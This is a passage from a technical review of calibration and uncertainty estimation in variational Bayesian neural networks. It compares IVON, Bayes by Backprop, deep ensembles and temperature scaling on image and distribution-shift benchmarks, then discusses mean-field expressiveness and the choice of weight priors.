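Shen and colleagues measured all of these except the signed error. On ImageNet they trained a 50-layer network with 26 million weights for 200 passes through the data, drawing one set of weights per step on each of eight processors. At test time they averaged the predictions from 64 draws. They compared IVON with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image networks, and AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. The ECE was 0.022 for IVON, 0.038 for SGD and 0.066 for AdamW. IVON was also the most accurate, at 77.5%, against 76.6% for SGD and 75.2% for AdamW.

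A wider comparison used the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per method. One competing method was Monte Carlo dropout, which trains an ordinary network while randomly switching off units, keeps doing so at test time, and averages the resulting predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0% | 0.589 | 0.074 | 0.170 |
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
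| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 | 0.139 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 92.5% | 0.256 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.108 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 | 0.096 |
| Five IVON models combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.087 |

The most informative comparison is between IVON and Bayes by Backprop. Both fit a mean-field Gaussian to the same objective from the same starting distributions, and both used 64 draws at test time. IVON had an ECE of 0.008, as did an older natural-gradient method, while Bayes by Backprop had 0.053, which is worse than plain SGD. This suggests that much of the poor calibration of Bayes by Backprop in this test probably came from the optimiser and not from the mean-field family. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Bayes by Backprop, because Shen and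 colleagues ran it at full KL weight, and Cheng and colleagues found that it does clearly better at low temperatures.

IVON's advantage also depends on tuning. With a starting curvature of 0.1 instead of 0.5, accuracy fell by only half a point, but the ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.039, about the same as SGD's. Shen and colleagues tuned every method on this one network and dataset, then kept nearly all the settings fixed elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, an 18-layer network still had an ECE of 0.021 with IVON and 0.113 with SGD. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from fitting the settings to one benchmark.

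### Why combining IVON models worsened the calibration error

The five combined IVON models had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score in the table, but their ECE was more than three times that of a single IVON model. The numbers in the table are enough to show that the cause is underconfidence.

Averaging several models' predictions can't produce a top probability higher than the average of their top probabilities. If one model gives 90% to "cat" and another gives 90% to "dog", the average gives neither label more than 50%. Combining models this way therefore can't raise average confidence, but it usually raises accuracy.

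A single IVON model was 92.7% accurate with an ECE of 0.008, so its average confidence was at most 93.5%. The combination's average confidence can't be higher than that, but its accuracy was 94.4%. It was therefore underconfident by at least 0.9 points on average, and by at most 2.9 points given its ECE of 0.029.

The deep ensemble had a lower ECE because its members were calibrated differently before averaging. The five SGD networks, each with an ECE of 0.040, were probably overconfident, as ordinary networks usually are, and averaging removed most of the excess confidence.

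Temperature scaling easily fixes this kind of underconfidence. It divides a network's raw output scores by a single number $T$, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. A value below 1 raises confidence and a value above 1 lowers it. $T$ changes only the outputs, whereas the posterior temperature changes the weight distributions. The NLL therefore matters more than the ECE when choosing between one IVON model and five combined ones.

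### Averaging over weights, or better mean weights?

IVON could beat SGD because its mean weights make a better single network or because averaging over draws improves the predictions. Shen and colleagues also tested the mean weights alone, so the two explanations can be separated. The table gives the ECE.

| Dataset and network | SGD | IVON, mean only | IVON, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
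| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| TinyImageNet, 18 layers | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| TinyImageNet, 110 layers | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 layers | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, most of the gain in accuracy comes from better mean weights, and most of the gain in calibration comes from averaging predictions over the posterior. On ImageNet, IVON was 0.83 points more accurate than SGD, and its mean weights alone gave 0.67 points of that gain. They gave only 0.003 of the 0.016 improvement in ECE, and a difference of 0.003 is well within the variation between SGD runs. Shen and colleagues suspect that training with noisy weights leads to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and that networks in these regions do better on new images.

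The other rows vary more. With 18 layers on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 categories), the mean network was worse calibrated than the SGD-trained network, so all the improvement came from averaging. With 110 layers on TinyImageNet, nearly all the improvement came from the mean network.

Averaging over weights tripled the ECE of a 20-layer network on TinyImageNet and left its NLL about the same. That network has only 272,000 weights and was right about half the time. It was probably too small to become overconfident, so lowering its confidence by averaging made its calibration worse. Averaging tends to help calibration when the mean network is overconfident and can hurt it otherwise.

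None of these comparisons includes an SGD network with temperature scaling, which might close much of the gap in ECE by fitting one number. Temperature scaling wouldn't change accuracy, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves the top label unchanged.

### Adding a calibration penalty to the objective

Other researchers find that variational networks need explicit help with calibration. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, blames a wrong prior or likelihood and the crude approximation of the posterior. Huang's remedy is to add a penalty to the variational objective and minimise

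$$-\mathcal{L}(q) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j)}\;\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the confidence on training example $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if wrong, and $k$ is close to 1 for predictions with similar confidence and smaller for others. Suppose the network makes ten predictions at 0.9. If nine are right, the differences $c_i - r_i$ add up to zero and the penalty is zero. If eight are right, they add up to −1 and the square root is 0.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Unlike the ECE, the penalty needs no bins, so gradient descent can reduce it smoothly. An earlier variant, *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (2023), adds a differentiable estimate of the ECE itself.

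Huang tested the penalty on CIFAR-100 with a 40-layer network of 2.25 million weights. Without the penalty, the variational network was already better calibrated than the ordinary one and slightly more accurate. The penalty cut the variational network's ECE by a further 50% and the ordinary network's by more than 20%. Stronger penalties lowered the ECE further but gradually reduced accuracy. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024) reports the same experiments and sets the penalty strength $\gamma$ to the value that gave the lowest ECE on 5,000 validation images without reducing accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

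The size of the benefit is hard to generalise. The KL weight in these experiments was 0.00035. With 45,000 training images, that is about 16 times the standard strength if the loss is averaged over examples, or about 1/2,900 of it if the loss is summed. Either strength would affect the baseline's calibration. The penalty also uses the training images, which the network usually gets right more often than new ones. Huang notes that other researchers instead hold back part of the training data for it.

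Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) argue in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* that variational training does not by itself make uncertainty high on wrong answers and low on right ones. They score a network by the share of its predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, using a threshold to separate certain from uncertain. On 8,483 chest X-rays, a variational network got 95% of the diagnoses right but scored 0.43. With a new loss term, it got 97% right and scored 0.90.

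Their loss pushes confidence above 0.9 for right answers and below 0.9 for wrong ones, then pushes entropy down for confident right answers and up for unconfident wrong ones. This separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibrating the network. A network that gives 70% confidence on cases it gets right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet the loss penalises it on every one of those cases.

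The baseline's score of 0.43 can also be read less harshly. Since only 5% of its answers were wrong, more than half of all its predictions must have been correct but uncertain. It was mainly underconfident, which would send many healthy patients for a second look but leave few errors unflagged.

Xu and colleagues give the ECE only for networks trained with the new loss, so their results don't show whether the loss improved it. The ECE was 0.006 on the X-rays. It was higher on the two smaller test sets, at 0.078 to 0.095 on retinal photographs (only 367 images) and 0.093 on skin lesions (only 754). Some of that error is noise, because a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance with 367 predictions spread evenly over five bins.

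Their adjustment after training shows that improving one calibration metric can worsen another. They fitted two temperatures, one for confident predictions and one for the rest, to minimise their own calibration measure. On the X-rays, that measure fell from 0.014 to 0.008, but the ECE rose from 0.006 to 0.010. Ordinary temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.004.

Neither Huang nor Xu and colleagues tested IVON. Both trained the means and standard deviations with SGD, much as Bayes by Backprop does. The IVON study also found Bayes by Backprop poorly calibrated, so the results are compatible. A mean-field Gaussian can be well calibrated on familiar images, but the variational objective doesn't guarantee it. A penalty may help when the optimiser doesn't achieve good calibration, though temperature scaling is simpler and worth trying first.

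### A protocol for a fair test

1. **Data.** Set aside validation data for choosing the starting curvature, the KL weight, any penalty and the output temperature. Use the test data only for the final measurement.
2. **Baselines.** Compare against an SGD network, the same network with temperature scaling, and a deep ensemble of five. Tune each as carefully as the variational network. AdamW alone is a weak baseline for images: on TinyImageNet with 18 layers it reached 47% accuracy, against 61% for SGD.
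3. **Seeds.** Train each method at least five times and report the mean and standard deviation. Xu and colleagues used a single seed, which can mislead badly. In the IVON tests, one starting curvature gave an average accuracy of 44% with a standard deviation of 31 points, and AdamW converged on only one of five seeds for the 110-layer network on TinyImageNet.
4. **Draws.** Report the result for the mean weights alone, then for increasing numbers of draws until the scores stop changing. Huang used 20 draws, Shen and colleagues 64, and Xu and colleagues 80, so their results are not directly comparable.
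5. **Metrics.** Report accuracy, NLL, the Brier score, and both the plain and the signed ECE, along with the number of bins and test examples. Add a plot of accuracy against confidence, and leave out bins with too few predictions to be reliable. Huang's cut-off was 100.

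## Testing the uncertainty under distribution shift

A network can be well calibrated on data like its training set and badly overconfident on other data. Researchers check for this with three kinds of test. The first corrupts test images with noise, blur or artificial fog, which keeps the labels valid and lets researchers increase the corruption in steps. The second uses natural shifts, such as photographs from new cameras, where the labels also stay valid but researchers don't control what changed. The third gives the network inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as letters for a digit classifier. Calibration can't be measured on these inputs because they have no correct label, so this test measures how well the network's uncertainty separates them from familiar inputs.

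### Corrupted images

In the first large comparison, in 2019, Ovadia and colleagues rotated and translated the test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by increasing amounts. The variational network had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It was less confident overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than those of any other method.

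The ranking was different on harder data. The CIFAR-10 test used 16 types of corruption at five strengths each. The table gives the median score across these 80 conditions and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the conditions exceeded. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier, median | Brier, 75th percentile | ECE, median | ECE, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
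| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Variational inference clearly beat the ordinary network, and at the 75th percentile its Brier score was second only to the ensemble's. But getting this result took a lot of work. The team made only one layer in each block variational, removed batch normalisation, changed the activation function and tuned the starting values with an automated search. On ImageNet they made only the last layer variational, which did slightly worse than an ordinary network (median Brier score 0.766 against 0.733, with 0.667 for the ensemble).

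On a dataset of 37 million online adverts, the fully variational network failed. Its Brier score was 0.512 and its ECE 0.254 at every level of corruption. About a quarter of the adverts got a click, so these are roughly the scores of a network that predicts "no click" with near certainty every time.

Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption than the originals, so the ensemble's lead did not come from its size alone. Five members gave most of the ensemble's benefit.

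In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with newer methods and compared each method's predictions with those from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples that Izmailov and colleagues had published. The last column of the table below gives the total variation, the share of probability one would have to move to turn a method's prediction into the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo prediction. "Strongest" means the highest of the five corruption strengths.

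| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, strongest | ECE, strongest | Total variation, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 68.9% | 0.217 | 0.390 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% | 58.4% | 0.268 | 0.353 |
| Early IVON | 84.2% | 61.7% | 0.086 | 0.290 |
| Ensemble of early IVON | 88.1% | 65.7% | 0.025 | 0.224 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | 0.075 | 0.310 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 90.3% | 59.2% | 0.055 | 0 |

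Here Bayes by Backprop was less accurate and less well calibrated than the ordinary network, the opposite of the 2019 result. But the two networks were different despite sharing a name. The 2019 version had only some variational layers and fitted the width of the prior to the data, while the one here used a fixed prior and a KL weight of 0.2. So a claim that "variational inference" is good or bad under corruption needs to specify how the network was built and trained.

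This table uses an older version of IVON than the one Shen and colleagues tested, which was far more accurate on clean images, so the table probably understates the current method's performance.

I don't think the last column is a good measure of quality. The ensemble of early IVON networks came closest to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified fewer of the badly corrupted images correctly than an ordinary network did. Seligmann and colleagues also mention the criticism that separate runs of the sampler disagree too much for the reference samples to represent the true posterior faithfully.

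### Natural shifts

Artificial noise is convenient for testing, but it does not always resemble the changes a deployed system meets. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts. Each cell gives the task's score (higher is better), then the calibration error (lower is better).

| Task and score | Ordinary | Bayes by Backprop | Early IVON | Deep ensemble |
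|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap: wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.487 / 0.382 | 0.500 / 0.333 | 0.249 / 0.236 | 0.520 / 0.283 |
| iWildCam: animals at new camera sites, macro F1 | 0.280 / 0.140 | 0.282 / 0.097 | 0.265 / 0.088 | 0.312 / 0.019 |
| FMoW: land use in other years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.310 / 0.526 | 0.306 / 0.448 | 0.300 / 0.514 | 0.342 / 0.271 |
| RxRx1: cells from new laboratory batches, accuracy | 0.083 / 0.262 | 0.038 / 0.045 | 0.003 / 0.009 | 0.122 / 0.071 |
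| CivilComments: toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 0.420 / 0.353 | 0.537 / 0.362 | 0.480 / 0.421 | 0.419 / 0.349 |
| Amazon: star ratings by new reviewers, accuracy at the 10th percentile | 0.453 / 0.067 | 0.527 / 0.154 | 0.458 / 0.053 | 0.453 / 0.058 |

Macro F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones. PovertyMap is a regression task, so its calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the prediction intervals. On the other five tasks, the team fine-tuned a pre-trained network and made only its last layer variational, so those results are not evidence about fully variational networks.

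The ensemble had the best score on all four image tasks. Bayes by Backprop was about as accurate as the ordinary network on three of them, and somewhat better calibrated. The variational methods did badly on RxRx1, which has 1,139 labels. Early IVON classified only 0.3% of the images correctly but had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.009, so again a nearly useless model had an excellent ECE. Narrower priors didn't help, and a KL weight of 0.2 raised the accuracy of Bayes by Backprop only from 3.8% to 4.6%, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary network.

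The result flipped on the two text tasks. Bayes by Backprop gained 12 points of accuracy on the worst group in CivilComments and 7 points on Amazon, while the ensemble gained nothing. Neither a smaller weight decay for the ordinary network nor last-layer versions of two other methods closed the gap. However, Bayes by Backprop also became more overconfident. On Amazon its calibration error more than doubled, and its negative log-likelihood got worse (0.898 against 0.815) even though more answers were right.

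The ensemble probably failed because all its members started from the same pre-trained language model and ended up close together, so their predictions differed little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from shared weights and still helped. Both text tasks used the same small transformer, DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to it.

CivilComments also shows that an average can hide a shift. The ordinary network was 91.6% accurate with an ECE of 0.012 over all comments, but 42.0% accurate with an ECE of 0.353 on the demographic group where it did worst.

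Some of the performance loss blamed on shift comes from batch normalisation. On Camelyon17, another WILDS dataset, a network that normalised with statistics stored during training lost a lot of accuracy on the shifted images. Computing the statistics from the test batch instead removed the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted images. Methods with different normalisation layers are therefore hard to compare under shift.

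### Foreign inputs

For foreign inputs, the usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Shen and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs on SVHN, a set of house-number images. IVON reached an AUROC of 89.2%, a modest gain over Bayes by Backprop (87.0%) and SGD (86.7%). IVON would still give the photograph a higher uncertainty than the house number about one time in nine.

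House numbers look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles. Inputs that closely resemble the training data are a harder and more realistic test. Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, trained small networks on 584 images to tell two types of radio galaxy apart, then tried them on two other sets of images. One contained optical photographs of galaxies, which look completely different. The other, MIGHTEE, contained the same two types of radio galaxy seen by a telescope with a different resolution and sensitivity.

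| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 4.16% | 14.76 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.94% | 12.77 | 40 minutes |
| IVON | 3.07% | 8.37 | 25 minutes |

On familiar galaxies IVON had the lowest error and the best calibration, though with only 104 test images the differences in error amount to about one galaxy. It also clearly separated the optical photographs from the familiar galaxies. But it could not reliably distinguish the MIGHTEE galaxies, which were observed with a different telescope. Bayes by Backprop did better on these, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best.

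The evidence for this is a set of histograms of energy scores, which are computed from a network's raw outputs and should be higher for foreign inputs. Mohan and Scaife give no AUROC. The MIGHTEE images had lower energy than the familiar test images, so a simple rule that flags high energy would have missed them. MIGHTEE galaxies have correct labels, so a network that classifies them well arguably doesn't need to flag them. But the paper doesn't report accuracy on MIGHTEE, so it's hard to say how much harm the missed shift would do.

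A genomics test in the 2019 comparison is more worrying. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and then added sequences from 60 other classes at test time. Even for the best method, a deep ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Some of these failures may come from the mean-field approximation. If the training data fall into two clusters with a wide gap between them, a sensible model should be unsure in the gap. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) proves that a mean-field Gaussian network with one hidden layer often can't represent this uncertainty.

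The argument is short enough to follow for a single input $x$, with clusters at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Each hidden unit computes a sum $wx + b$, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With independent weights, the sum has variance

$$\sigma_w^2 x^2 + \sigma_b^2$$

which is smallest at $x = 0$ and grows in both directions. The mean of the sum changes along a straight line, so in the gap it lies between its values at the two clusters. A unit's contribution to the variance of the output rises with both the mean and the variance of its sum. In the gap, then, no unit can contribute more than it does at one of the two clusters. Adding up the units gives, for any $x$ in the gap,

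$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(-1)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(1)]$$

If the network's standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most about 0.14 anywhere between them, however wide the gap. When the input has several dimensions, the theorem covers lines through the origin and lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles.

Correlated weights would remove the restriction. If $w$ and $b$ both have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are perfectly negatively correlated, the variance of the sum becomes $0.01(1-x)^2$. This is zero at $x = 1$ and 0.01 at $x = 0$, so the variance of the unit's output can be higher in the gap than at the cluster.

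Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) replied in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks produce such correlations even when their weights are independent. Suppose a first-layer unit computes $1 - x$ and the next layer multiplies it by an independent weight $a$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The result, $a - ax$, has an effective offset $a$ and an effective slope $-a$, which are perfectly negatively correlated, and its variance is again $0.01(1-x)^2$. They concluded that making a mean-field network deeper is a reasonable alternative to giving it a more complicated weight distribution.

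Both sides' proofs are correct. Foong, Burt and colleagues themselves showed that deeper mean-field networks can represent uncertainty in a gap between training points. But the networks they trained often still failed in similar ways. Even if a good setting of the means and standard deviations exists, another setting may score better on the variational objective, or the optimiser may not find the good one.

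Seligmann and colleagues ran a practical version of this test on small tabular datasets, leaving a range of input values out of the training set and testing on that gap. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, Bayes by Backprop had the best log-likelihood of all methods on an ordinary test split (−0.98, where higher is better). On the gap it fell to −64, against −4.4 for a deep ensemble and −3.4 for early IVON. The uncertainty on the −64 is ±79, so a few very bad splits probably account for most of it. Early IVON avoided such a large drop, but it was the worst method on the ordinary split. On a second dataset, about house prices, the gap hurt Bayes by Backprop far less.

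### When an accurate posterior predicts badly

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did very badly on corrupted images even though it doesn't use the mean-field approximation. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In the simplest case, a pixel is dark in every training image, so the posterior over its weights stays as wide as the prior.

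Suppose that 100 pixels are always dark in training, that the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, and that noise then raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. Each unit in the first layer receives an extra random signal with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2 \times 1^2} = 5$$

If the unit normally receives sums of around 2, the extra signal swamps them, and the average over draws is close to a guess. An ordinary network with weight decay avoids this problem because the data don't affect the weights of the dark pixels. Weight decay therefore shrinks these weights towards zero, and those pixels add almost nothing when lit.

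Dark pixels are one case of a wider problem. If any weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, the data can't determine the weights in that direction. For example, the difference between neighbouring pixels in photographs is usually small, and noise makes it larger. To address this, the paper proposes a prior that is narrow in the directions where the training inputs barely vary.

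Ignoring the pixels that were always dark in training turns out to help a network label noisy images correctly, which is what its user wants. You could still defend the Bayesian network's uncertainty, since the training data give no grounds for assuming that those pixels don't matter.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also argue that many approximations that need less compute avoid the problem. For a mean-field Gaussian, the family itself can't be the reason, because at its optimum the distribution over weights that the data don't constrain is also as wide as the prior. Any protection would have to come from training that stops short of the optimum.

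In IVON, for example, when a weight's gradient is always zero, its running curvature estimate only shrinks by the factor $\beta_2$ at each step. With $\beta_2 = 0.99999$, a starting curvature of 0.5, a weight decay of 0.0001 and 50,000 training images, the weight's standard deviation after 100,000 steps is about 0.010, compared with 0.45 for the prior. Such a network would nearly ignore the lit pixels, which protects its accuracy but also removes the uncertainty that a wide distribution should add as a warning. This might partly explain why IVON missed the MIGHTEE galaxies, though that experiment doesn't test it.

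### Temperature scaling under shift

On familiar data, temperature scaling is competitive with all of these methods and takes little computation. However, its single parameter is fitted on clean validation data, and the right value changes when the data do. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 results above, temperature scaling cut the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but its 75th-percentile ECE was still 0.180, against 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advert data, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave a higher median ECE than no correction (0.113 against 0.097).

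Temperature scaling can worsen the calibration of newer image models under strong corruption. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older networks with models that had far more pre-training. The newer models were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs, and corruption at first improved their calibration, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. Temperature scaling helped them a lot on clean images, but for one of them, EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the strongest. It still improved the calibration of the older ResNet and Vision Transformer models.

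Whether the model was overconfident or underconfident before scaling explains most of this. A model that is 90% accurate on clean yes-or-no questions but only 85% confident gets a fitted temperature of 0.79, which raises its confidence to 90%. If a shift then lowers both accuracy and raw confidence to 80%, the model would be perfectly calibrated without scaling, but the same temperature raises its confidence to 85%. An overconfident model gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. Under shift, this correction is usually too small but in the right direction.

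Overconfidence under distribution shift remains a problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested 16 pre-trained image encoders on satellite and aerial photographs, with a simple classifier on top of each. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under medium artificial cloud and 15% under the heaviest, and nearly every model became overconfident. Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles could correct this. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a distribution over functions, roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

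Their ensembles were limited because all five members were simple classifiers on the same frozen features. If cloud distorts the features, every member receives the same distorted input. This resembles the failure of the text ensembles in WILDS, and it suggests that ensemble members need to differ in more than the last layer.

The ranking of models by calibration on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. Under medium cloud, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Picking the model that is best calibrated on familiar data is therefore close to picking at random if the goal is good calibration under this kind of shift.

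### Methods built for shift

A Bayesian last layer can be seen as temperature scaling with a separate temperature for every input. Marković, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate*, make this explicit. Their method keeps the body of the network ordinary and gives the last layer's weights a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, which all the classes share. For an input with features $x$, it divides every class score by

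$$s(x) = \sqrt{1 + q\lVert x\rVert^2 + x^\top \Sigma\, x}$$

The last term is large when $x$ points in a direction that the training data did not constrain. A score of 2.2 might become 2.0 on a familiar input with $s = 1.1$ but only 0.73 on an unfamiliar one with $s = 3$. The method adds back a small constant variance $q$ before each minibatch. Without it, $\Sigma$ would keep shrinking, $s$ would approach 1 for every input, and the network would grow more confident just from training longer.

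They trained this layer on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of pre-trained image networks, and set a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that also passed.

| Familiar and foreign images | Temperature scaling | Variational last layer trained by gradient descent | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
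| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The new method was better on all three pairs, without losing accuracy. The results under natural shift were less clear. The team fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet and tested it on four shifted versions of the dataset. The new method had the best average accuracy and negative log-likelihood of the three methods, but both leads over the older variational layer were within about one standard deviation. On sketches, its negative log-likelihood was the worst of the three.

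They also tested on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Every method's ability to flag these unfamiliar images peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy held steady or improved. This should concern anyone who selects models on familiar data.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, instead make the prior over the weights depend on the test input, which has no effect on the weight distribution in an ordinary Bayesian neural network. For a yes-or-no question, the prior density of a setting of the weights is proportional to the product of $p(1-p)$ over all the training inputs and the test input, where $p$ is the probability of "yes" that those weights give. This product is largest when $p$ is 50% for every input. Weights that give the test input a probability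 of 99% get about a twenty-fifth of the density they would have if they gave it 50%.

The training labels outweigh this preference for uncertain predictions when an input resembles the training examples, but they have little influence on unfamiliar inputs, for which predictions become more uncertain. Because the shifted data isn't available in advance, the method trains on many tiny random samples of the training set, some of which are unrepresentative by chance.

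In two artificial problems, the method was the only one of four to get the pattern of uncertainty right. On real data, including corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it was the best or close to it, but the main results measure accuracy and prediction error, so they don't establish that its uncertainty is better calibrated under real shifts. The corrupted-image test was also fairly mild, since 10% of the training images already had the corruption that dominated the test set, and the comparison did not include a deep ensemble or a mean-field network.

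## Choosing the prior: which weights it drives to zero

Slavutsky and Blei changed the prior to make predictions less certain on unfamiliar inputs. Most research on priors instead aims to push as many weights as possible to zero during training. The prior affects training only through the KL term, so in practice it determines how strongly training pulls a weight towards zero, given the weight's current mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

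We can compare the rules on a single weight, the one from the training section with 1,000 examples and a loss curvature of 0.5, holding all other weights fixed. The value that fits the data best, $\hat w$, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5} \approx 0.045$.

### Gaussian priors shrink every weight by the same factor

The plain Gaussian prior has the density $p(w) = \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \sigma_p^2)$, and its KL cost is the formula that goes back to Hinton and van Camp:

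$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - \sigma_p^2}{2\sigma_p^2}$$

The slope of this cost with respect to the mean is $\mu/\sigma_p^2$, so the pull towards zero is proportional to the weight's size and fades as the weight shrinks. For the example weight, training settles at

$$\mu = \hat w \times \frac{500}{500 + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

The weight shrinks by 0.2% with $\sigma_p = 1$ and by 17% with $\sigma_p = 0.1$. Weights of 0.5 and 0.005 with the same curvature shrink by the same fraction, so neither reaches zero.

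The Gaussian penalty also pulls $\sigma$ towards $\sigma_p$, so unneeded weights stay noisy. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, showed the effect on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 1,000 units. With a Gaussian prior, the fit quickly got worse as they added units.

### A narrow Gaussian added to a wide one

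Blundell and colleagues mixed two Gaussians, both centred on zero, one wide and one very narrow:

$$p(w) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \sigma_2^2)$$

The KL term has no closed formula here, so Bayes by Backprop estimates it from the random draws, as $\ln q(w) - \ln p(w)$.

If the two Gaussians have equal shares and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, the narrow one has the higher density within about 0.03 of zero. The prior pulls a sampled weight of 0.01 towards zero with a strength of 98, but a weight of 0.5 with a strength of only 0.5. Small weights therefore collapse towards zero, while large ones stay close to the values that fit the data. The drawback is that the user has to choose both widths and the mixing share, which determine what counts as small.

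### The log-uniform prior and relevance determination

The log-uniform prior has no preferred scale. Its density is

$$p(|w|) \propto \frac{1}{|w|}$$

so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 1 and 10. It comes from dropout, which multiplies a layer's signals by random noise during training. Kingma and colleagues asked which prior would make training with Gaussian noise of a fixed relative size $\alpha = \sigma^2/\mu^2$ an exact case of variational inference. Only the log-uniform prior did, because with $\alpha$ fixed its KL cost doesn't depend on $\mu$.

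They kept $\alpha$ at 1 or below, because larger values made the gradients too noisy. Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit and gave each weight its own $\alpha$. To reduce the noise they trained $\mu$ and $\sigma$ directly, as Bayes by Backprop does, instead of $\mu$ and $\alpha$. They also fitted a formula for the KL cost that is accurate to within 0.009 at every $\alpha$:

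$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right) + 0.636\,\bigl[1 - S(1.873 + 1.487\ln\alpha)\bigr]$$

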